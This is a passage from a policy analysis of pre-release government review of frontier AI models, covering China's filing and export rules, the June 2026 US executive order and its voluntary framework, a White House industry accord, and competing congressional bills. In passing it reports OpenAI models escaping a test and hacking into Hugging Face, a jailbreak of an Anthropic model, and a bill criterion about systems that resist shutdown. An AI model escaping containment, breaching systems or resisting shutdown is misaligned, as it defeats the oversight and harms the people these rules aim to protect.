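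The CAC has extended the rules to AI that runs on phones and, since July 2026, to AI companions that imitate people. A draft revision of the general internet rules, published that month, would require training data to conform to core socialist values, according to United Daily News' *大陸修網路信息管理辦法 言論、帳號、AI全面納管*. The Chinese case therefore gives some support to the worry that a checkpoint will acquire new purposes. It gives stronger support to the narrower point that poorly drafted rules can allow long delays. The 2023 measures neither set a deadline for decisions nor let companies launch if officials took too long, so officials could hold up launches for months without any change in the law.

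### Progress in spite of the gate

Supporters of approval rules can draw the opposite lesson. Chinese models have stayed fairly close to the leading American ones, and by June 2026 more than 700 million people in China, over half the population, used generative AI. A rule that applies to every public chatbot evidently did not stop the industry from growing or keep ordinary people from using AI.

It is hard to say how much registration slowed Chinese developers, since there is no comparable China without the rule. They have much less computing power than their American rivals. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of October 2026, the largest training runs among released Chinese models used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. A shortage of chips could easily hide the effect of a few weeks' delay at launch.

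The design of the registration requirement also makes it less of a burden. It applies when a service opens to the public, so a company can keep training its next model and using the current one internally while the CAC reviews its application. Developers also know the review criteria in advance. If a model gives an unacceptable answer about Taiwan, its developer can add a filter or do some extra training, and neither makes the model much worse at programming or mathematics. A review for dangerous capabilities would be a greater burden, because the skill that lets a model attack a network is largely the skill that lets it find and repair faults. China's experience is good evidence that a country can keep up in AI while requiring content tests, but much weaker evidence that it could do so while holding back the strongest models until someone had shown that they were not dangerous.

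### What a content test misses

According to Sheehan, the rules as written do not require tests for cyberattacks. The CAC would accept the filing for a model that avoided every forbidden political topic, even if the model could break into a bank's network.

CAC staff test the finished service with its filters in place, while the US government's testers often get versions with reduced safeguards. If the developer also publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filters, so testing the online service reveals little about what these users can do.

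In 2026 the police inspected AI models and services that had completed filing or registration and found that most operators still focused their safety work on preventing wrong output and had no verifiable control over how people used the model's output and data. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. The report, written for the China-based World Internet Conference, lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent, so the idea has some support among companies that already have to file.

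### Changes after Claude Mythos

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, said Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had changed the balance between cyber attack and defence, and called for a platform to supervise AI safety, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026). During a CAC campaign against misuse of AI applications, the developer MiniMax had to add safeguards against generating malicious code.

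Sheehan expects the CAC to add cyber tests to the existing filing. If a Chinese model suddenly reached the level of Mythos, he thinks government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure would get it before the public so that they could repair their systems. But the CAC's November notice still describes the 2023 procedure and the same criterion of influence on the public.

The largest formal change has come from a different ministry and concerns exports. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported meetings about such limits that included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. It would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and require a licence to export AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities. Companies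 would also need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of any model that meets one of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, and only four had reached the parameter threshold, according to ChinaTalk. The top-ten condition is much vaguer, because the draft names no ranking body and a model might qualify by ranking highly on a single narrow measure.

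These controls would cover some of the foreign users whom the filing rules don't, but the exceptions are wide. The ministry's explanation, reposted by ITHome (IT之家), says open-source releases would get licences automatically, almost as soon as a company applies. Selling access to a restricted model over the internet would be exempt, and so would technology that is already public. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule is final. For now, developers only have to register covered exports in advance, a requirement that took effect on the day of the announcement, according to the National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

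Companies have nevertheless changed what they release. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before launching it in November, and Moonshot AI did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Alibaba published the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to the proposed export ban. But Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights in August, two months before the draft appeared, so commercial caution and informal signals from officials probably explain part of the shift.

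China's economic planning agency said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. If the standards add a hacking test to the filing, the CAC will have grounds it now lacks for stopping a dangerous model. Unless the rules also set a deadline, it will be able to take as long as it likes to decide.

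## The US executive order of June 2026: from a 90-day draft to a voluntary 30 days

Claude Mythos Preview changed policy faster in Washington than in Beijing. In early May 2026, a month after Anthropic revealed the model's hacking abilities, a senior White House official was talking about keeping advanced models off the market until they were proven safe. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily show some models to the government for up to 30 days before release.

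### How the review became voluntary

The administration had previously opposed new rules for AI developers. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, discussed Mythos with technology companies and trade groups. It was also considering a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The plan would not have affected sales to other customers.

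Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, described something much broader, saying the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. Taken literally, this was an approval requirement with the burden of proof on the developer. The White House soon softened its position. Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, said the White House was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" and wanted to support innovation rather than bureaucracy. Daniel Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* recounts both remarks.

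An early, unsigned draft would reportedly have made the review mandatory (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). The draft that Trump planned to sign on 21 May made the review voluntary. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, compared that draft with the final order and found the same clause ruling out compulsory licensing in both. The May draft let developers give the government access for up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

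The White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the signing but cancelled the event hours beforehand. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the president's former chief AI adviser, had lobbied against the draft overnight. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted", and Trump said he did not want a "blocker" getting in the way of the American lead over China.

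Twelve days later, Trump signed a nearly identical text in private. BGR lists two notable differences: the 90 days became 30, and the Secretary of Commerce joined the officials whom the agencies must consult. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought that Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger argument. Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because developers could run the review alongside their other preparations without postponing a launch. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), he added that the 30 days were calendar days. For a developer that takes part and cannot run the review alongside its other preparations, the shorter period saves up to 60 release-days per model.

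### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, applies to "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold on a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. Neither computing power nor biological capability counts, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone design a pathogen would not be covered. Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered while they are still building it, but they cannot work this out themselves because the benchmark is secret.

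Sacks wrote that the framework was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and that new version numbers of existing models would not count. The order contains no such limit. Once one model passes the order's threshold, every later version that is at least as capable passes it too. The government would see perhaps one model per developer each year on Sacks' reading, but on the plain reading it could soon be asking for every release.

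The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The period counts back from the start of this staged access, although many summaries describe it as 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and hospitals on 1 October and to everyone on 1 December, the government's access could begin on 1 September, three months before the public launch. Under the May draft it could have begun on 3 July.

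The order does not provide for a decision at the end of the 30 days. It implies that developers may then release their models, since none of them needs permission, but it does not say so. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* criticises the lack of rules on when the clock starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when the period ends. It proposes a maximum period followed by automatic permission to release, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons.

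The government and the developer jointly choose the trusted partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a legal analysis, notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing them. Officials therefore help decide which companies get a powerful tool before their competitors.

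Finally, nothing in section 3 may be "construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This only stops officials from citing section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, because section 5 preserves whatever powers they have under other laws. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt coerced would have to sue on other grounds. A later president could replace the whole order without Congress's approval.

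The order also aims to get weak systems repaired. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Other provisions are meant to bring defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

### The case against approval

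Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, was responding to Hassett's idea of requiring approval. Lyons (2026) was responding to the same idea in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, published by the American Enterprise Institute on 8 May. Both were therefore arguing against a stricter rule than the one Trump signed.

Castro and Lyons both reject the comparison with drugs. Castro considers a model an information product, closer to software or publishing than to a pill, and points out that Americans do not normally need the government's permission to publish. This raises legal questions about free speech, which matter more when review is compulsory. Lyons objects, as Carpenter and Ezell did, that nobody can measure a model's risks the way a trial measures a drug's. Developers still cannot stop their models from hallucinating (stating falsehoods as fact),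 so he doubts that officials could certify a model as safe and thinks a certificate would give people false confidence.

Lyons is right about certificates, but a reviewer can look for one specific danger without vouching for everything else. His own account of Mythos shows this, since he credits Anthropic with finding the problem by testing the model before release. Outside testers with the same access could have found it too. Tests will still miss some dangers, whether the developer or the government runs them.

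Castro also warns about delay. Developers work in cycles of months, and he notes that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. His warning is fair for approval with no time limit, as the FDA's slow reviews before 1992 showed, but much less relevant to a fixed review window. Even Sacks, who had fought the May draft, thought developers could fit 30 days into their normal preparations.

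His argument about politics is stronger. If release requires permission, a company's next product depends on its relations with whoever is in office. Castro asks readers to imagine Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War if the government could also have held up all the company's commercial releases. The department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. In July the Cato Institute (2026) also warned that an AI version of the FDA would probably punish companies that had fallen out of favour.

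Supporters of approval can answer that a statute can restrain officials with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, none of which the voluntary order contains. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another opponent of licensing, called the administration's approach a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The government also forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June, shortly after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, so keeping the review voluntary did not remove the political risk. But Castro is still right about approval without a deadline, because a company loses sales while it waits, even if it eventually wins its appeal.

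Lyons adds that licensing protects large companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic can pay for compliance far more easily than a startup can. He notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023. A rule limited to the most capable models avoids most of this problem, because a company that can train one has already raised a great deal of money. It could still hurt a small developer that finds a cheap way to train such a model, and that developer is the most likely to challenge the incumbents.

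Castro also argues that software was already insecure and Mythos only made it easier to exploit. He would rather repair the systems and give CAISI more money to evaluate models. Few supporters of review would object to either, and the order itself combines access with repairs. But someone has to find each flaw, write the fix and persuade thousands of organisations to install it, while an attacker can start using a model on the day it becomes available. Castro's argument is a good reason not to suppress a model indefinitely, but a weak objection to giving defenders a few weeks' head start.

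Lyons also argues that developers can police themselves. No law made Anthropic hold back Mythos, but it chose to share the model with a small coalition, including Amazon and Google, so that they could improve their defences. He expects reputation and lawsuits to push other companies the same way. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) drew the opposite lesson from Mythos three days later in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). It praised the plan to screen models and called for an end to reliance on voluntary, developer-led oversight. Hatheway, in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that self-regulation fails when a company's commercial interests diverge from public safety, and wants tests that do not depend on the company's word.

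Mythos shows that a leading company will sometimes hold back a dangerous product, but it cannot settle this disagreement alone, because a mandatory rule is meant for companies that would release one anyway. Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent against the worst cases, because victims of a cyberattack would have to show which model the attacker used, and the damage could exceed what the developer could pay.

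### Would foreign and open-weight models fill the gap?

Castro also argues that American rules would not stop foreign developers from building frontier models, and that anyone could download the open-weight ones. The rules would burden American companies, while determined criminals would find the same capabilities elsewhere, much as people who want strong encryption can get it whatever the large American providers offer.

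Whether this is right depends on how far open-weight models trail the leading closed ones, and Castro gives no figure. Epoch AI estimated the lag at about four months in 2026. Britain's AISI put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks, the ones that matter for the June order. The table shows how much of its lead a developer would keep if it had to wait before release while its open-weight rivals kept to their schedule.

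| Lag of open-weight models | Lead with no wait | Lead after a 30-day wait | Lead after a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 122 days | 92 days | 32 days |
| Seven months | 213 days | 183 days | 123 days |

A 30-day wait uses up a quarter of a four-month lead, and a 90-day wait uses up nearly three-quarters. These are the worst cases for the American developer, because any part of the wait that overlaps with its own testing adds no delay. Rivals may also learn from the leading model once it is public, for example by training on its answers, in which case a delay slows them down too.

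China's developers are also less free than Castro's argument implies. They must file with the CAC, and Tencent and Moonshot AI recently cut back their models' cyber functions. But the proposed Chinese export controls would hardly slow the publication of weights, so restraint depends largely on the companies.

By the same figures, a wait can improve security only for a limited time. If an open-weight equivalent appears after 122 days, holding the American model for longer does not keep the capability from attackers, who can by then use the equivalent without safeguards. Castro is therefore right that a ban or an open-ended review would fail. But a shorter wait does deny attackers the capability while it lasts, provided that nobody else releases it first or steals the weights.

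The lag also gives defenders a deadline, which is the best argument for a short delay. If criminals will be able to download something like Mythos in four months, banks, hospitals and software companies need to find and repair their weaknesses before then, and for that they need the model before attackers get it. A 30-day delay with access for trusted partners gives the most important defenders a head start. After the public release, a small software company that would never become a trusted partner still has 92 days to check its own code with the same model. A 90-day delay would leave it only 32.

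This reasoning works only if defenders can use the model during the delay. Under the order, the government's 30 days come before the trusted partners get access, so for up to a quarter of the four-month lag, only officials and the developer might be looking for flaws. It would make more sense to give partners access at the same time as the government. The right number of days also depends on the lag. If open-weight developers cut it to two months, a 30-day wait would take up half of it.

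### The framework of August 2026

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. An official confirmed on 3 August that they had finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day White House staff reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The administration decided to show the text only to participating companies. Even allied governments did not know whether they could become trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

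Outsiders know the framework's contents mostly from people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't define those capabilities or risks. It excludes open models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, found that some companies that publish weights feared customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval, though these companies might welcome having fewer obstacles. The exclusion also leaves out the releases that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American review would probably not have reached them anyway, so the main loss is the chance to examine American open-weight models before anyone can download them.

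Two reported details undermine Sacks' claim that the review need not delay anything. Officials asked companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, which leaves less work to do during the 30 days. They also want the models kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs and limited employee access. Nolan takes this to mean that the developer's own staff would have restricted use of the model while the government examined it. If so, engineers could not improve the model in the meantime, which would add much of the 30 days to the schedule.

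People who otherwise disagree about regulation criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies have read it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted a civilian agency in charge, where the public could question its decisions. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a left-right coalition was calling for publication by September. Open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Lyons had predicted that a mandatory scheme would favour large companies. This voluntary one also gave them an advantage, because they knew the rules and their smaller competitors did not.

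The most visible use of early government access by autumn was Google's. On 30 September the company announced Gemini 4 Argon and limited it to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. It said it was voluntarily giving the government early access, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reported that Google set no date for a wider release, which would follow only after testing with government agencies and trusted partners. Google presented the restriction as its own choice, and Anthropic had done much the same with Mythos before any framework existed, so it is hard to tell how much the order changed.

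### The White House accord of 29 September

The day before Google's announcement, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promised to do four things:

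- monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to hack into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it as well;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the results and making sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord goes further than the June order by covering biological and chemical threats as well as cyberattacks. It also applies during training, so it covers models that no customer has seen. The lack of such coverage had become obvious in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from a test and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. But the accord contains no review window and no rule for stopping a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports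 that the government does not appoint the auditor and that the signatories agreed on no common testing method. A company could legally launch a model despite a damning audit. The auditors also face a problem that Peltzman described in medicine, where buyers have reason to distrust an evaluator whom the manufacturer pays.

The signatories accepted that governments might later write these steps into law, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that they agreed on dates with the administration in early December. They are to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board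 committees meet by then to review compliance.

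## Bills and proposals for government review with a deadline

Review under Trump's June order is voluntary, and the order doesn't specify what happens if officials find something alarming on day 30. Several bills in Congress and a proposal from OpenAI would make review mandatory. They differ mainly in whether the reviewer can stop a release and what happens if the deadline passes without a decision.

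### Four designs

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected to the order as soon as it appeared. He argued in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that although Anthropic had cooperated with the government over Mythos, the country could not count on every developer to do the same.

On 10 November Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the bill would have the Commerce Department write rules for "covered foundation models". Before a model's first release, and again after any substantial modification, developers would have to give the NSA access to it and explain how they had trained and tested it and planned to launch it. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone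 make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported in September that the NSA would have 30 days for the review, with the option of a single 30-day extension.

If the NSA finishes in time, the developer generally has to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model, so the bill works as an approval requirement. If the NSA does not finish, the developer may go ahead, and the bill works as a review window. The 60-day deadline limits the NSA's review but not the time the developer may need to carry out the recommendations. If, on day 55, the NSA recommended a safeguard that takes three months to build, the model would come out on about day 145. If it recommended something that no developer could do, such as proving that nobody will ever misuse the model, the result would be a ban.

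OpenAI had proposed a weaker form of compulsory review in June, the day after Trump signed his order. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a federal law that would strengthen CAISI and require it to test the most capable models before release. Under the blueprint, CAISI would recommend improvements and "not … approve or block deployments". The blogger thezvi quotes this line with approval in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Fatima Faisal Khan's clause-by-clause analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), points out that the developer may release the model if CAISI misses its deadline.

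The two proposals treat a late reviewer the same way, but only OpenAI's would let the developer launch after the reviewer finds a danger. OpenAI relies on other pressures to stop a reckless launch, including published safety reports, annual outside audits and legal liability. Khan considers liability the most important of these and the least developed, since the blueprint covers it in a single principle and never defines the "severe risk" that would trigger it.

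thezvi expects the missing veto to matter less than it seems. If a test result were bad enough, he argues, national security officials would act with or without specific authority, and the large developers would cooperate. The government's suspension of two Anthropic models in June makes this plausible. But the real decision would then take place outside the legal procedure, with no published criteria and no deadline. Leaving the veto out of the law would not remove it, and developers would lose the protection that a written rule could give them.

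By September OpenAI was asking for more. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory safety rules that depend on a model's capabilities and apply only to a few well-funded laboratories. He also wanted governments to set common safety standards for when development should slow or stop, but he did not name a body with the power to enforce them.

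Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, has also tried to make testing compulsory. In July he announced a bill to test frontier models before deployment, as Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reported. His later Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. It is less clear whether the board could stop a launch or what would happen if it did not finish within the 45 days. If the law guaranteed only access, a developer could release the model on schedule despite the board's objections.

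Warner wanted checks before release, while much of a rival bipartisan bill, whose backers include the Republican Ted Cruz, dealt with reporting incidents after they happen. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back," Warner said in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*. On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Cruz objected, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*.

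The fourth proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, goes much further than the others. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced it in September. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI, according to a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the pause covers development, it would reach training and internal use, which the other three proposals mostly leave alone. The pause would have no fixed end date, since it would depend on Congress and the president setting up the agency.

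What the permanent ban covers depends on the definition. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a summary that covers systems able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Crowell & Moring list narrower criteria, among them the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured computer systems without authorisation and to keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban might cover existing models, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July and Lehane writes that AI is already accelerating parts of the company's research. If a model had to meet every criterion, the ban might not yet cover anything.

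| Proposal | Reviewer | Time allowed | Can the reviewer stop a release? | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | In effect yes, through binding recommendations | Developer may release |
| Warner's bill | AI Safety Board | Access 45 days before release | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Fixed deadline | No | Developer may release |
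| Sanders–Casar bill | Agency still to be created | No limit | Development stops until the agency exists | The pause continues |

An older Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and forbid deployment by anyone who had not met its requirements, with a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to the text on congress.wiki. At the minimum rate, a developer that launched 30 days early would pay $30 million, which a large company might accept to beat a rival. thezvi makes the same objection to fines in general, doubting that even a billion dollars would be enough by itself.

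If reviewers miss the deadline, a default of release exposes the public to the risk of an unchecked model, while a default of waiting leaves customers without it. A default of release also makes it important to define when the review period starts. A developer could submit the model on the first day and the training records on the twenty-fifth, leaving officials five days to read them. Officials who were running late could declare a submission incomplete. The rules would therefore have to list in advance what a complete submission contains. For most models, that list is shorter and less contentious than the criteria for safety.

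### Third Way's case for checking every model

Mike Sexton, who advises on AI policy at Third Way, a centrist think tank close to the Democrats, makes the clearest case for a universal rule in *Check Before Launch* (2026). He wants the government to decide whether each new frontier model is safe to release and to keep those that fail off the market.

He argues that Americans already expect someone to check cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. He concedes that catastrophes caused by AI are still theoretical, but says that the capabilities, especially for hacking, already exist. Most developers cooperate with CAISI's voluntary tests but could stop at any time, which he argues no one would accept from the makers of other hazardous products.

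Sexton also argues that the government has intervened in release decisions even without a law. In June, officials cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after another company told them of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Sexton says they had not evaluated the model systematically or found it riskier than others. He doubts that a similar report about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have had the same result, and asks whether the administration was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Department of War. On this view, a compulsory process would protect developers as well as the public, because every company would face the same test.

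Sexton gives eight requirements for such a process:

- It applies to every laboratory that releases frontier models in the United States, defined by both the scale of training and capability.
- An independent evaluation covers all the serious risks before launch.
- Evaluation continues during development and after release.
- Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get access first.
- Decisions to block or release a model are time-limited and, where possible, reversible.
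- The public can see as much of the reasoning as is practicable.
- Compliance is light enough not to deter competitors.
- Reviewers consult agencies that hold relevant secret intelligence.

Either CAISI could do the work or the government could license private auditors, which he calls independent verification organisations. He acknowledges drawbacks to both. Agencies can be slow, and a president could use CAISI's authority for purposes other than safety. Private auditors would be further from the White House, but the laboratories would pay them, so they might approve whatever their clients submitted. They would also have more trouble getting access to classified information. Under the FRONTIER Act, the best-known version of the idea, the Secretary of Commerce still gives the order to stop a model, and nobody has to decide before launch whether to block it.

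His evidence of unequal treatment is thin. He cites a comparison of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 as programming assistants to show that they had similar capabilities, but this is weak evidence of how dangerous either was. One of his precedents, cars, is also mistaken. American carmakers themselves certify that a new model meets federal safety standards, and regulators later test samples and order recalls. Crash safety regulation is therefore closer to a system of targeted holds than to drug approval.

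The argument about favouritism is better. Castro fears that a licensing law would give officials another weapon against companies they dislike, while Sexton thinks it would replace the one they have. But a new approval law would not by itself repeal the export-control powers that officials used in June, a problem Sexton does not address. Unless Congress also limited those powers, a company could pass the official test and still lose its product a week later.

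Sexton denies that he wants to give the government a "standing veto", which he says already exists. But a rule that keeps failed models off the market is a veto, and the useful question is how a law would limit it. His fifth requirement could mean that a review must end by a set date or that a hold expires after some time, and he doesn't say what happens if the review is late. If the model could then be released, his plan would test every frontier model but indefinitely delay only those with a demonstrated problem. If the model had to keep waiting, the plan would resemble drug approval before user fees. Most of what he writes supports compulsory testing, but he says little about why a model that nobody has found dangerous should wait longer than the tests take.

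### Whether reviewers can keep up

If a developer may release its model once the deadline passes, the review matters only if the reviewer can finish in time. Khan draws this conclusion about OpenAI's plan, and it applies equally to the American AI Security Act. A government that disliked the law could cut the reviewer's budget instead of repealing it, with much the same effect.

CAISI is small for the job. Sexton put its budget at $15 million in August, and the AP reported $10 million a year in November. Congress has not formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so an administration can reorganise it at will. The draft act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June, would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. Sexton wants at least that much under either of his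 two routes, and cites the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, in support.

The workload depends on what counts as a new model. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each released two new models a year, the upper end of Belfield's estimate for training runs, there would be ten reviews a year. But OpenAI alone went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026. Four versions from each of five laboratories would mean 20 reviews. There could be 40 if smaller variants count or a few more companies reach the frontier. The table shows the average number of models under review at once and the reviewer's budget for each if it did nothing else.

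| Covered releases a year | Models under review at once (30 days each) | Models under review at once (60 days each) | Money per model at $10 million a year | Money per model at $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.6 | $1 million | $10 million |
| 20 | 1.6 | 3.3 | $500,000 | $5 million |
| 40 | 3.3 | 6.6 | $250,000 | $2.5 million |

CAISI could probably run some kind of test on every frontier release even now. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, which is a little over two a month if it started in late 2024, the date FedScoop gives. Thorough testing is harder. Britain's AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy test, so a reviewer cannot wait until a model arrives to start designing one. It has to build harder tests all year, whether there are ten releases or 40, and most of the extra money would have to go to that work.

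Averages also don't show busy periods, and developers often launch close together. Suppose CAISI has staff for two thorough 30-day reviews at a time and five companies each submit a model on the same day. If nobody may release without a decision, two models come out on day 30, two on day 60 and one on day 90, for a combined delay of 120 days past day 30. If models may be released by default on day 30, there is no extra delay, but three reach the public without a thorough review. One 30-day extension, as in Gottheimer's bill, would let CAISI examine four of the five, with a combined delay of 90 days. CAISI could also divide its staff among all five and examine each less carefully, as an overloaded agency might.

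The example suggests that modest spare capacity would help more than a stricter default. If CAISI could handle five reviews at once, it would complete them all by day 30 and the default would never apply. Developers could pay for this, as drug companies have since 1992. Five companies splitting a $100 million annual budget equally would each pay $20 million. But the money would not make the reviewer independent of them. Khan notes that OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with the companies it tests, and that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. She thinks the government could acquire the access and expertise to work alone, but that cooperating with industry is quicker.

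Private assessors might not be faster than government ones. An industry of certified auditors would have to start from scratch, and Khan suggests that a government team could be quicker and more independent, with only about five laboratories to examine.

People also disagree about which part of government should do the testing. Gottheimer chose the NSA, and he argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI whose comments thezvi reproduces, prefers a civilian agency that tests mostly in the open, because secret testing could become a compulsory approval requirement without any announcement. Secret tests are also harder to challenge, but publishing exactly how a reviewer tests for weapons knowledge may help the people it is trying to stop, so some of the work will have to stay classified. Khan adds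 that agencies do not yet have workable arrangements for sharing secret intelligence with model testers.

OpenAI's plan also risks leaving a gap between state and federal rules. The company wants federal law to replace state laws on the same dangers. Congress can cancel a state law on the day a bill takes effect, but the tests meant to replace it may take years to build. California's frontier safety law, SB 53, is already in force with its own penalties. Khan warns that if it disappeared before CAISI was ready, neither the state law nor federal testing would be in place for a time. Congress could avoid this by letting the federal law override state laws only after CAISI had shown that it could finish its reviews on time.

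### The free-speech objection

Castro's point that Americans do not need permission to publish rests on a strong legal tradition. A prior restraint is a rule that stops someone from publishing until an official agrees, rather than punishing them afterward. American courts presume that direct government bans on publication violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. An approval rule for AI would be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge if releasing a model counts as speech.

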